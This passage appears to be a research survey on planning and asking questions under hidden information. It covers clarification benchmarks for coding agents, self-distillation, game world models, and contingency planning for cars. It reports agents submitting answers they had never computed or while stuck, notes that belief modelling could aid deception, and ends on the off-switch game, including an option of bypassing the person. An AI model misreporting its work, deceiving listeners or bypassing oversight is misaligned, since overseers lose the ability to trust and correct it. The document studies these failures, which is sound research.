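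Weak reasoning in general could explain some of these failures, so the researchers also looked only at problems that a model could solve once it had the missing fact. Gemini's score on blocks rose to 53.8%, but its score on logic didn't change. In a separate test, models could answer "not sure" when a problem lacked a fact. Of the block problems, 41.8% lacked one, but Gemini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o answered "not sure" in only 0.7% to 4.6% of cases.

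These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. The main test also required the models to choose a question, with no penalty for asking, so it measured whether they could find a useful question but not whether they would have asked it without being told to.

### Coding agents that may ask

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used 500 real software issues to test whether agents ask for missing information. They had GPT-4o shorten each issue's description and gave the full version to a simulated user. Unless told to ask questions, the agents almost always went ahead with the short description. When the prompt made them ask, they solved up to 74% more issues than with the short description alone. Claude Sonnet 4 then reached 89% of the performance it had with the full description, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

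In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) let the agent decide whether to ask. Each of their 300 tasks hid three to five facts that the agent couldn't look up or easily guess, such as how short a racing car's pit stop must be to count as "quick". The agent could use a tool to ask a simulated colleague. The table gives the results for database queries, where a pass means success in at least one of three attempts.

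| Model | Passed with all facts given | Passed when it had to decide whether to ask | Share of missing facts it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% |

On changes to large software projects, the best model passed only 9.4% of tasks when it had to decide whether to ask.

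The pass rates understate how often the agents asked, because missing a single fact fails the task. An agent with an independent 61% chance of asking about each of four facts would ask about all four only 14% of the time. The last column is the better measure, but even there the GPT models failed to get most of the missing facts.

The models also failed for different reasons. Trinh and colleagues used a language model to classify more than 3,600 failed attempts. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs and seldom noticed that anything was missing, while Claude often did. In 45% of the failures that the classifier attributed to poor alignment with the task, Claude wrote that it was stuck and then submitted an answer anyway. This behavior is closer to that of a planner that estimates the odds but still acts as if it knew the answer, though a habit of always submitting something would produce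 the same behavior.

An agent may also need to investigate before it notices that information is missing. When Claude had only the task description and couldn't inspect the database, the share of missing facts it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asks all its questions at the start may therefore miss important ones.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The reward was 0.3 for a question about a missing fact and -0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of missing facts the model had found. Ignoring that final reward, asking a question raises the expected reward whenever the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training, the model asked better questions and passed more tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software changes, and vice versa, so the model probably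 learned something more general than a list of things to ask about. Every relevant question gets the same reward, which works here because every missing fact is essential. In ordinary work, an agent would also have to judge whether an answer matters enough to interrupt someone for it.

Newer models do well when their instructions tell them to ask. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agent questioned a simulated client for as long as it chose, then wrote the software without further help.

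| Model | Passed with no questions | Passed after asking questions | Passed with all requirements given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra did best among the nine models in the main test, passing 67% of tasks after asking questions. The researchers didn't report how it does when given all the requirements, so its 33 failures may have come more from programming mistakes than from missing facts. Some failures came from misunderstanding. When the researchers checked what the agents had understood, the agents gave wrong answers on 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained, depending on the model.

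This is good evidence that current models can find out what they need. It is weaker evidence of whether they would ask unprompted or stop in time, because the instructions required them to ask questions and there was no penalty for asking extra ones.

### Medical questions that add little

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) comes closest to including a useless delay. Yang and Wu showed three models 50 synthetic patient records, each at four stages, with between 25% and 100% of the recorded facts visible. Each model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or pass the case to a doctor. It wasn't told how much of the record was still hidden.

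When the whole record was visible, Qwen 3.8 27B still asked for more information in 50% of cases, compared with 6% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. Qwen had no way of knowing that the record was complete, and asking carried no penalty, so a careful doctor in its place might also have asked, even though the behaviour resembles that of a planner that keeps waiting.

Yang and Wu also checked whether Qwen chose useful questions. In 105 cases where it asked and a fact was available, they compared the effect of the fact it requested with the effect of a random one.

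| Result after one more fact | Fact Qwen chose | Random fact |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Gave a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Share of its diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

Qwen's own choices seem to have made it more likely to give a diagnosis, though the difference is only borderline statistically significant. There is no clear sign that they made it more accurate. In the 81 cases where the two facts differed, Qwen's choice led to a better outcome in 16 and a worse one in 16.

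An averaging planner would also treat good and bad questions alike, and so would a model that correctly accounted for the value of information but was poor at predicting which symptom would settle a diagnosis. To tell these apart, a tester would have to ask the model to estimate how much information each question would yield.

The same weakness may appear in longer consultations. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) found that extra turns usually brought more low-yield questions and little improvement in the model's hypotheses. Getting the right facts does seem to matter. In *AIPatient Arena* (2026), every model scored higher on diagnosis in consultations where it had gathered enough information, though some of those patients may have been easier to diagnose.

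### Using sampled worlds to choose a question

Sampling possible worlds can help an agent ask better questions. ClarifyGPT, an earlier system, writes several programs from the same request and asks the user about points where they behave differently. If every program does the same thing, the missing detail probably doesn't matter. According to *CONTRA* (2026), ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions, and *CONTRA* adds a step to filter them out.

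Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) worked the idea out fully for a version of Battleship in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*. A captain can fire up to 40 shots at ships hidden on an eight-by-eight board, and can ask up to 15 yes-or-no questions of a partner who sees the whole board.

Their program samples boards that fit everything the captain has seen and heard. A language model suggests several questions, and the program turns each into a few lines of code that it can run on every sampled board. It then scores each question by

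information gained = *H*(ε + (1 − 2ε) · *p*) − *H*(ε).

Here *p* is the probability, according to the sampled boards, that the true answer is yes, and ε is the chance that the partner answers wrongly. *H* is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. The best question splits the boards evenly. With ε at 0.1, such a question provides 0.53 bits of information, and a question whose answer the captain already knows provides none.

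The program also has to decide whether to ask a question or shoot. Suppose the best square to shoot at contains a ship on 40 of 100 equally likely boards, and the partner always answers correctly. A question divides the boards into two groups of 50. In the "yes" group, the best square hits on 30 boards, and in the "no" group, a different square hits on 25. Asking first raises the chance of a hit from 40% to 55%. The program multiplies this figure by 0.95 because the hit comes later, which gives about 52%. That is still more than 40%, so it asks. A useless question would leave the chance at 40%, or 38% after the same reduction, so the program would shoot.

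PIMC could start from the same 100 boards and still misjudge the questions, because it would choose a separate square for each board. It would then conclude that the next shot was certain to hit and give the useful and useless questions the same score. Grand and colleagues' program has to choose one square for all the boards that share an answer, as the information-set rule requires.

The help made a large difference to weaker models. Llama 4 Scout's targeting score, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards hitting ships without wasting shots, rose from 0.367 to 0.764. GPT-5 scored 0.716 without help. On matched boards, Llama with help beat human players 82% of the time and beat GPT-5 67% of the time, at about 1% of GPT-5's cost.

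When the program chose better questions but not the shots, the scores of Llama and GPT-4o rose by less than 0.03, because the models made poor use of the answers. Most of the gain came when the program also used the sampled boards to choose the shots. GPT-5 gained little from either kind of help.

The program looks only one question ahead, so it can miss pairs of questions that are useful only together. It also needs a way to generate plausible boards. That is easy in Battleship, but a freelance programmer would need a model of everything the client might want.

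### Good beliefs and poor actions

In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) looked for the point at which reasoning goes wrong in three open language models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. They trained simple statistical models, called probes, to predict a hidden fact about a game from a language model's internal activity. They also asked the language model directly and compared its answers with the probes' predictions.

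The games included a three-player version of Kuhn poker and The Chameleon, a party game in which all but one player know a secret word. In four of five comparisons, the probes predicted the hidden fact better than the model's own statements did. So a model may contain useful information about an opponent's card that doesn't appear in its statements. This information became less reliable as the games went on. By the tenth round of a simple repeated game, changes in the model's beliefs matched the changes required by Bayes's rule less than half as well as they had at the start.

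In that repeated game, the model and an opponent each choose A or B, and a table gives the payoffs. The opponent chooses at random with fixed odds that the model has to work out. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that making the best choice given the belief they read from the model's internal activity would have raised its expected payoff in about 95% of games. Llama achieved only 34% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

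This failure is different from PIMC's. The opponent's odds never change, so the model's choice doesn't affect later rounds or reveal extra information. A planner that sampled the opponent's next move and averaged the payoffs would choose correctly. The language models failed at a simpler step, choosing the action that their fairly good beliefs supported. They were also biased towards particular action letters.

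Telling the models what they appeared to believe changed their choices but didn't reliably improve their payoffs. The prompt shown for the repeated game allowed only a one-letter answer, with no written reasoning, which probably made the task harder. The three models are also much weaker than the best models of late 2026.

Reports on full poker are mixed. In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) first trained a model to imitate good play and then rewarded it for individual steps. The model's explanations began to sound more like an expert's, but its play remained inaccurate. Their later system, ToolPoker, let the model use outside tools and played much better. *PokerSkill* (2026) reports that language models can play expert-level poker without extra training or a program that solves the game. Even a winning record would not show that a model hides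 its cards well, as PIMC's results in Kuhn poker illustrate.

### How training can teach unearned certainty

Simulated conversations may be one source of overconfidence in language models. A researcher simulating a negotiation may have a single model write both the buyer's and the seller's lines. The model then has access to the seller's lowest price when it writes the buyer's offer, so the buyer can name a suitable figure without asking anything. *Is this the real life?* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared simulations of this kind with ones in which each speaker had only their own information. The models did better when one of them had all the information, and struggled when it was divided. A model trained on the first kind of conversation could learn to make offers as confidently as the buyer does, even when it lacks the seller's information.

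Researchers have since divided the information more carefully. In both *Ambig-SWE* and *SWE-Clar*, one model plays the client and has the full requirements, while the agent sees only the client's replies. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) limits the all-seeing view to a teacher model, which sees a simulated user's state of mind and trains an assistant that can't see it. The training is still a second way for hidden information to influence the assistant.

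A teacher who can see the jewels demonstrates the right route many times, with the jewels on each side equally often. The teacher always takes road B, then turns left half the time and right half the time. A student who copies this perfectly without seeing the jewels will always take road B and then turn at random. Like Thompson sampling, the student chooses each action as often as that action would be best if everything were visible. If a guide at the fork sold directions cheaply, the teacher would never buy them, so the student would learn not to buy them either.

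Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review a popular training method that has this structure, called on-policy self-distillation:

1. The model tries to solve a problem.
2. A copy of the model, with the correct solution added to its prompt, reads the attempt and gives its own probabilities for each next word.
3. Training moves the original model's probabilities towards the informed copy's.

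At each position, the quantity that training reduces is

Σ *p*ₜ(*v*) · log(*p*ₜ(*v*) / *p*ₛ(*v*)), summed over the possible next words *v*,

where *p*ₜ is the informed copy's probability and *p*ₛ is the learner's. The method is attractive because it gives feedback on every word without needing a larger model as teacher. In its first tests, it matched ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics while generating far less text. Later work found that it could also lower performance, by up to 17% in one case.

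The harm seems to be worse for agents that act over several steps. Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, describe a task in which an agent had to find the most common artist in a user's music recommendations. With a hint that named the right data source, the model fetched the recommendations, counted the artists and submitted the answer. After self-distillation, and without the hint, it followed the same two-step pattern but looked up playlists instead of recommendations. It declared the task complete before counting anything, then submitted a value it had never computed. In the worst case, agents trained this way did worse than the same model before training.

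Similar traces appear in mathematics. *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026) reports that students who saw only the question sometimes referred to "the given solution", though only their teachers had seen one.

*PAST* (2026) proves that a student may learn nothing from a teacher that uses hidden information and always succeeds. Suppose a student must write ten binary digits that are all the same, but chooses each one by tossing a coin. It succeeds on average once in 512 attempts. In each attempt, the teacher knows a random digit that the student can't see and recommends it at every step, so the teacher always succeeds. But averaged over many attempts, the advice at each step is half zeros and half ones, the same as the student's coin tosses, so the student learns nothing from it.

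Teachers with extra information don't always harm their students. *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) cites a study in which self-distillation worked when the extra information was a rule that applied to every problem, and failed when it was the answer to one problem. A student can learn a shared rule once and keep it. The paper also describes an earlier driving system whose teacher saw the exact state of the road. The student saw only camera images, but these showed much of what the teacher knew.

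As one repair, *DemoPSD* (2026) proposes following the teacher less closely wherever the teacher's hidden information changes its advice a lot. Su and colleagues instead add a short hint to the prompt when a model keeps failing a task, then let it practise again. They keep the hint in the prompt when they reward successful attempts, so the model is never trained to reproduce a hinted answer without the hint. In 78% of the successful attempts they analysed, the hint mainly decided a single step, and the model could learn the remaining steps in a form it could use later. Across their tests, average scores were 7% to 58% higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

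Privileged information can't explain all overconfidence. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) finds that a student can become too certain even in ordinary distillation, when it learns from only one of a teacher's possible answers to each question. Su and colleagues measured task success, so their results support the idea that the training they studied teaches agents to act without evidence, but don't directly show that it makes agents ask people fewer questions.

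### Keeping private facts private

An assistant usually conceals information because it is confidential. Suppose a scheduling agent has been told that a manager will be in hospital on Thursday, and a colleague asks for a meeting that day. The agent should say that the manager is unavailable and leave out the reason. An agent that planned as though everyone already knew everything would not account for the harm of giving the reason, just as GIB did not account for the harm of an informative bid.

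Avoiding the word "hospital" may not be enough to keep the secret. If the agent says "he's well" whenever the manager is well, and "I can't discuss that" whenever he is ill, the refusal reveals the illness. The agent has to give the same reply in both cases, just as a poker player sometimes bets a weak hand so that a bet doesn't reveal a strong one. A good confidentiality test would therefore have an outsider guess the secret before and after seeing everything the agent said and did, and compare the two guesses. It would also check that the agent still arranged the meetings, since an agent could keep the secret by refusing every request.

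Telling a model to keep information secret is weak protection against leaks. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) gave models hints in a section marked as secret and told them never to mention having received any, but reports that this instruction didn't work. *SWE-Clar* has a second model check each of the simulated client's replies, partly to stop the client from volunteering more than the agent asked for.

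The Chameleon is a harder test because players have to share and conceal information in the same message. Each player gives a one-word clue that should show they know the secret word without revealing it to the player who doesn't. Sobotka and colleagues' main results concern what players infer from these clues and don't establish how well the models hide the word.

Better modelling of who knows what would help an agent keep a patient's diagnosis from an employer. It would also help the agent deceive, because the agent could work out which false statements a listener cannot check. A high score for keeping secrets is therefore reassuring only if the agent is also open with people entitled to the facts, including its user and its overseers.

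## What happens when the planner searches a learned or written world model?

In most of the examples so far, the planner had the true rules of its problem. An agent in an unfamiliar game, kitchen or street needs a *world model*, which predicts the results of its actions. A language model may write the world model as code, or a neural network may learn it from recorded experience.

When information is hidden, the planner also needs a second model, of what the agent can know: what it will observe after each action, and which possible worlds still fit what it has observed. In the story of the two roads, the first model includes the fork on road B and the jewels down one branch, while the second includes whether there is a signpost at the fork. Road B is worth 100 with a reliable signpost and −450 without one, although the roads lead to the same places in both cases.

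PIMC's overconfidence comes from the second model, because PIMC assumes the agent will later know everything. The planner can therefore send the traveller down road B even when its world model predicts the result of every action correctly.

### Games written as code

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro write whole games as Python programs. Their team at Google DeepMind used the following method:

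1. The agent records five games played at random.
2. The language model reads the rules and the recordings. It then writes functions for the legal moves, the next state, the score and what each player sees.
3. Automatic tests compare the program's predictions with the recordings, and the language model corrects the errors, using up to 500 calls.
4. For a game with hidden information, the language model also writes an inference function. This takes what one player has seen and done, and guesses a full history of the game, including the deal and the other players' hidden moves.
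5. ISMCTS, the shared-tree search described earlier, uses the program and the guesses to choose a move.

The researchers tried this on ten games, including four they invented so the language model couldn't have seen them before. In nine of the ten, the agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro when that model chose its own moves. Five of the games had hidden information, and the agent played 100 games in each seat. The accuracy figures come from games that the language model hadn't seen while writing the code.

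| Game | Accuracy of rules | Accuracy of inference | Result against Gemini, playing first | Playing second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 98.3% | 100% | 8.90 points to 3.31 | 8.80 points to 4.73 |
| Leduc poker | 99.8% | 100% | −0.03 per game | +1.55 per game |
| Gin rummy | 74.6% | 53.8% | Gemini forfeited 99% | Gemini forfeited 100% |
| Quadranto (invented) | 100% | 98.6% | Won 91%, lost 8% | Won 75%, lost 18% |
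| Hand of war (invented) | 98.1% | 93.6% | Won 35%, lost 56% | Won 33%, lost 62% |

The gin rummy result is weak evidence about planning because players had to work out for themselves which moves were legal, and Gemini almost always failed to produce a valid one. Against a planner with the true rules, the code-writing agent forfeited 94% of its games. Forfeits also contributed to its defeat in Hand of war, making up 50 of its 118 losses. With a simpler inference function that guessed only the current state, it never forfeited, and the results were roughly even.

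Gemini 2.5 Pro both wrote the code and played against it, so the comparison is a good test of whether a language model does better by writing a simulator and searching it than by playing directly, but it doesn't measure how well the agent hides its cards. The basic form of ISMCTS can't plan a bluff, and nobody trained an opponent to exploit the agent. The Leduc poker results also varied widely.

In these tests, the recordings revealed the hidden cards and moves afterwards. Lehrach and colleagues also tried recordings that never revealed them. With those recordings, inference accuracy in bargaining fell to 67% and the agent's lead over Gemini shrank. The agent scored 7.03 points to Gemini's 5.91 when playing first, and 7.07 to 7.02 when playing second.

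### Possible states and likely states

To test an inference function, Lehrach and colleagues replay its guess through the program and check that the replay produces exactly what the player saw and did. A guess that passes is possible, but they acknowledge that the test doesn't guarantee that the function produces each possible state with the right probability.

Suppose a Kuhn poker player has the queen and faces a bet. The opponent has either the jack or the king. An inference function that always returns the jack will pass every test of this kind, and so will one that always returns the king. A planner using the first function will always call and a planner using the second will always fold, and an opponent who adapts can exploit either habit.

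The right probabilities depend on how the opponent plays. Lehrach and colleagues define their target belief by assuming that the other players choose each legal move with equal probability. Even an inference function that computed this belief perfectly would therefore repeat PIMC's mistake of leaving the jack and king at 50% each after a bet. An equilibrium player who bets after a check has the king 75% of the time.

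If the recordings reveal the hidden cards, the tester can use a stricter test, which is to get a probability for each card and average the logarithm of the probability given to the card the opponent held. Against the equilibrium player, a function that gives the king 75% scores −0.56 on average, and one that gives it 50% scores −0.69. A function that is certain of the jack scores negative infinity the first time the opponent holds a king. But this test would fail on recordings of random play, because random players bet the jack as often as the king.

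### A belief function that passed its tests and lost every game

A more basic problem is that random play may never reach the situations that matter. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) first shows this in a small board game with no hidden information. If the game reaches its move limit, the player with more material wins. This rule decides 2.5% of random games but about half the games between competent planners.

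If a rule matters in a share *r* of random games, the probability that *N* such games all miss it is

(1 − *r*)^*N*.

For this rule and 40 test games, the probability is 36%. A program without the rule can then pass every test, but a planner using such a program scored 40.4% against one using the true rules, where evenly matched players score 49.5%. Showing the language model more examples didn't help. In 12 attempts where the error messages included the correct results, models from the GPT-5.4 family never produced the missing rule. When the rule was included in the instructions, they wrote it correctly at once.

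Aguilar Martín then built a game called Beacon to show the same problem with beliefs. Each of two players has a secret type, 0 or 1. They take turns making eight moves each, and every turn offers one safe move and one that loses immediately. The safe move depends on the mover's own type, so a single safe move reveals that type. If both players survive, each guesses the other's type. If exactly one guess is right, the player who made it wins. Otherwise the game is a draw.

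He gave one player a belief function that was correct everywhere except at the final guess, where it reversed the opponent's type. Players who move at random reach that guess in only one game in 65,536, and 8,156 checks across 2,000 random games found no mismatch. The player using the belief function then lost all 1,200 real games.

A wrong belief function caused the losses in these games, not strategy fusion. The planner did solve sampled worlds separately, as PIMC does, but it drew all 1,200 games when both sides had the correct belief function. None of the repairs to the search would therefore have prevented the losses.

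### Why transition tests cannot detect a wrong belief

The tests that Beacon's faulty function passed did check beliefs, but many tests of world models check only transitions. Aguilar Martín shows that no number of transition tests can detect a wrong belief model.

Each transition test uses a record (*s*, *a*, *s*′, *u*), which gives the full state, the action, the next state and the reward. If two world models have the same rules but different accounts of what the players can see, they predict the same *s*′ and *u* for any *s* and *a*. They therefore get the same score on every test, even if only one account is right. Aguilar Martín calls this result definitional, since it follows directly from the records leaving out what the players can see.

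He demonstrated it with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square. When the instructions included this rule, a language model wrote a program that passed every test. When they omitted it, the model's program still scored 100% on transitions, but it gave the correct view of the board only 2% of the time and the correct set of possible states 18% of the time. The language model had no way to guess such an arbitrary rule, so the important failure is that the transition test did not distinguish the two programs.

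Records that include what each player saw can reveal some of these errors. Lehrach and colleagues test observations, so their method can catch some of them, but it is still vulnerable to wrong probabilities and rare situations.

### Adding a game by a competent player

The fix for Beacon required changing only one of the 2,000 random test games. Aguilar Martín replaced it with a game played by a competent planner using the true rules. That game reached the final guess, and the test found four mismatches in 8,190 checks and rejected the belief function.

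One game was enough because every competent game of Beacon reaches the faulty situation. If only one competent game in 100 did so, a single game would miss the fault 99% of the time, and the tester would need about 300 games for a 95% chance of finding it. More generally, according to Aguilar Martín, if a belief function was fixed before the test and passes *N* games, then with 95% confidence at most ln(20)/*N* of such games, or about 3/*N*, reach a situation where it is wrong. After 1,000 competent games, this limit is 0.3%. It holds only for games played in the same way as the test games.

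The fix also needs a trusted copy of the rules to supply the correct answers, which a game's designer has but the maker of a household robot does not. Aguilar Martín's checks compare sets of possible states, so they would still miss a function that listed the right states but gave them the wrong probabilities.

Beacon is evidence that this kind of failure can happen, but not that it is common, because Aguilar Martín wrote both the game and the faulty function by hand. In Kuhn poker, a planner using programs written by language models played as well as one using the true rules, and 80 random games are almost certain to cover all 12 information sets. In Leduc poker, random games also covered nearly everything that competent players reached, because good players tend to avoid long sequences of raises. In Beacon, by contrast, only competent players survive long enough to reach the difficult part.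 Driving is more like Beacon, since a car steered at random would crash long before it reached a difficult junction.

### A robot looking for a fridge

A robot's world model is often a neural network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called a latent state, and predicts how those numbers will change. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes networks that also summarize past observations and use the summary to assign probabilities to the current latent state, and these probabilities work as a learned belief.

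A learned state can leave out a hidden fact altogether. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) separates this from ordinary uncertainty, where an engineer knows which quantity is hidden and can track its likely values. If a robot learned from camera images that don't show temperature, its latent state may contain nothing about heat. The planner could then sample any number of possible states without any of them representing an overheating pan.

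Other models represent the hidden object but predict only one future. Feng, Ost and colleagues (2026), in *EpicWorldModel*, give the example of a robot looking for a fridge that is out of view. If the fridge was on the right in the training data, the model predicts one on the right, even in a kitchen where it is on the left. Their own model predicts several futures for each sequence of actions, and the planner picks the sequence with the lowest value of

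distance from the goal − β · disagreement between the predictions,

where the distance covers all the predicted futures and β sets the size of the exploration bonus.

The planner must use the same actions in every predicted future, so strategy fusion can't occur. But this also makes the planner open-loop, so it assigns no value to what the robot will see on the way. The bonus compensates by rewarding the robot for going where the predictions disagree.

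Feng and colleagues tested this in simulated kitchens. The table shows how often the robot reached the fridge.

| Share of the fridge visible at the start | One predicted future | Several futures, no bonus | Several futures, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | 0 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 50% to 80% | 2 of 7 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 80% to 95% | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| At least 95% | 10 of 22 | 21 of 22 | 19 of 22 |

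The samples are very small, but as expected, the bonus helped most when the fridge was mostly hidden and may have slightly hurt performance when the robot could see it from the start. Hidden information can't explain all of the single-future model's failures, because the model also missed the fridge in 12 of 22 attempts when it was in plain view.

The bonus can also reward the wrong thing, because the robot receives it for any unpredictable sight. A flickering television could attract the robot as strongly as an unexplored corner where the fridge might be.

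*Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) reports a similar need for exploration with world models written as code. A system that learned without seeing the hidden states did best with an exploration weight of 1, while a comparison system that saw them during learning did best with a weight of 0.

Success rates alone don't show whether a robot failed through overconfidence, so *Learning Counterfactual World Models for Embodied Reasoning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes measuring the share of failures in which the planner chose a plan with a high predicted value and got a low actual value. A traveller who expects 100 from road B but meets the bus would count as such a failure, while a traveller who never found a route would not.

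### The pedestrian behind the van

In driving, the hidden fact is often whether someone is behind an obstacle. Suppose a car travels at 14 metres per second, about 50 km/h, and needs 14 metres to stop. A parked van 30 metres ahead has a 1% chance of hiding a pedestrian about to step out, and the car can't see behind the van until it is 10 metres away. Slowing gently loses 1 point, braking hard loses 20 and hitting the pedestrian loses 1,000.

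A planner that solves each imagined future separately finds no benefit in slowing down yet. In the empty future, the car never needs to brake. In the future with a pedestrian, the plan can account for the pedestrian from the start, so the car can keep its speed for now and brake hard with 14 metres to go. Keeping speed therefore seems to lose at most 0.2 points on average, compared with at least 1 for slowing gently.

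When the car is 14 metres away, it still can't see behind the van. Braking hard now loses 20 points for certain, while carrying on loses 10 on average, so the planner carries on, with a 1% chance of hitting someone. If the car had slowed gently to about 43 km/h, it could have stopped within the 10 metres it can see. That plan loses only 1.2 points on average, including the occasional hard stop. A planner that considers only the most likely future does no better, because that future contains no pedestrian.

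### Keeping one plan until the futures can be told apart

*Contingency planning* prevents this mistake by requiring one shared plan for all the futures until the car can tell them apart. The planner chooses the shared part to minimise

loss during the shared part + Σ P(*o*) · [loss of the best continuation after seeing *o*], summed over the possible observations *o*.

The branches depend on what the car will see, as the information-set rule requires. In the van example, the shared part of the plan must last about 1.4 seconds at the car's current speed. If the plan branched after half a second, it would again rely on information about the pedestrian while the van still blocked the view.

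Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, tested a planner of this kind in a simulation of a car driving over a hill. As the car nears the top, the distance it can see falls from 50 metres to 15. At the target speed of 15 metres per second, it needs 22.5 metres to stop, not counting reaction time.

They compared three planners. The first ignored what might be over the hill and couldn't stop in time when a stationary car appeared. The second was the same planner with a safety check that took over when a hidden car could make the plan unsafe. It stopped in time, but it also braked hard when the road was empty, then sped up until the check intervened again. The third slowed down in advance and didn't need the check to intervene. It aimed for the best result if nobody appeared, but accepted a plan only if the car could still stop safely whatever came into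 view.

The guarantee depends on the car correctly detecting everything in its line of sight and on hidden vehicles staying within assumed limits on speed and acceleration. Nyberg and colleagues also list three real collisions between Waymo's driverless cars and road users hidden by a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV. The collisions caused only minor injuries, and the reports assign no blame, so they show that hidden road users are a real problem but not that the cars' planners made this error.

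Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving*, simulated a busy junction where buildings and other vehicles blocked the view. Their planner prepares an efficient plan and a cautious one, which share their first half-second. It also limits speed in both plans based on where hidden vehicles might be, so safety doesn't depend on the shared half-second alone.

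| Planner | Collision? | Time to cross |
|---|---|---|
| Same planner, ignoring hidden vehicles | Yes | – |
| ST-RHC | No | 17.9 seconds |
| Control-Tree | No | 16.4 seconds |
| Contingency planner | No | 12.5 seconds |

The two slower planners nearly stopped, while the contingency planner never dropped below 1.6 metres per second. This shows that a planner can be cautious without losing much time, but one scenario can't show how often the method would prevent a crash.

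Contingency planning can also help when the planner can see every vehicle but doesn't know what the drivers intend. *CoPlanner* (Zhong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) keeps the first four seconds of an eight-second plan the same across several possible continuations, then averages the plan's score over them. On 1,118 simulated driving scenarios, this scored 93.13 out of 100 overall, up from 91.97 when the planner judged a single future over the same eight seconds. The gain came from comfort and progress, while the collision score worsened slightly, from 98.73 to 98.26.

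CoPlanner averages over only three continuations of each shared start. If a danger had a 1% chance of appearing in each continuation, all three would miss it 97% of the time. Nyberg and colleagues avoid this by considering every position a hidden vehicle could reach, however unlikely, which may make the car slow down for dangers that almost never occur. None of these studies, including the one by Zheng and colleagues, tested a hidden pedestrian.

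### Learning from lucky successes

An agent can also learn from recorded experience without a world model. Around 2021, researchers began training sequence models, such as Decision Transformer, to predict the next action from the situation and the total reward that followed. To get good behaviour, the user specifies a high reward, and the model produces the actions that usually came before one.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) shows why this fails when chance affects the result. Suppose the recordings contain many travellers who chose a road and a turn at random. Every traveller who got 100 had taken road B, and about half had turned each way. A model given a target of 100 will therefore take road B and turn at random, like the student who copied an all-seeing teacher. More recordings won't help, because the successful travellers really did take road B, and selecting only them leaves out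 those who guessed wrong and met the bus.

The paper proves that such models can reliably reach only goals that don't depend on chance. In this example, asking for 10 works because road A always gives 10. Labelling each recording with the average result of its plan would also work, because both routes along road B would then be labelled −450.

Planners that search a world model, such as those for the kitchen robot and the junction, avoid the problem by predicting what follows each action, whether good or bad. But a world model can reintroduce the error if its predictions are too optimistic. The *World Models* survey describes a training method that shifts predictions towards higher rewards to encourage an agent to explore. That may be useful in a simulator, where failure does no harm, but a planner that relied on the same predictions at the fork would overestimate road B again.

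## What if the hidden information is what a person wants?

A household robot is tidying a living room when it finds a bundle of old letters. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner wants them thrown away. Throwing them away scores 10 points if the owner wants them gone and −20 if the owner wants to keep them. Leaving them alone scores 0. The owner is about to go out and won't be back before the recycling collection, so this is the robot's only chance to ask. Asking interrupts the owner, which loses 1 point. The robot can also carry on dusting and decide about the letters later.

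The same analysis applies when the hidden fact is a preference instead of a card. Throwing the letters away is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot asks, it gets 10 in the 60% of cases where the owner says yes. Otherwise it leaves the letters alone, so asking is worth 6 − 1 = 5. The robot learns nothing about the letters by dusting, so its best option afterwards is to leave them, which is worth 0.

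| First step | Averaging planner's score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Throw the letters away | −2 | −2 |
| Leave them for good | 0 | 0 |
| Ask, then decide | 5 | 5 |
| Carry on dusting, decide later | 6 | 0 |

A planner that averages over solved worlds, as the QMDP rule does, plans as if it will have learned what the owner wants by the time it finishes dusting, so it skips the question and gives up 5 points. It would ask only if dusting carried a larger penalty than asking, even though the answer is worth up to 6 points.

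A voting planner throws the letters away. That is the best action in 60 of every 100 sampled worlds, and asking is best in none. (Dusting first does equally well in every world, so this assumes that the planner breaks ties in favour of finishing the job.)

### The off-switch game

Researchers have studied the same choice as a question of control, asking when a machine would let a person stop it. In the model of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person. The robot wants to maximise the person's payoff but doesn't know *U*. It has three options:

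1. Act immediately, bypassing the person.
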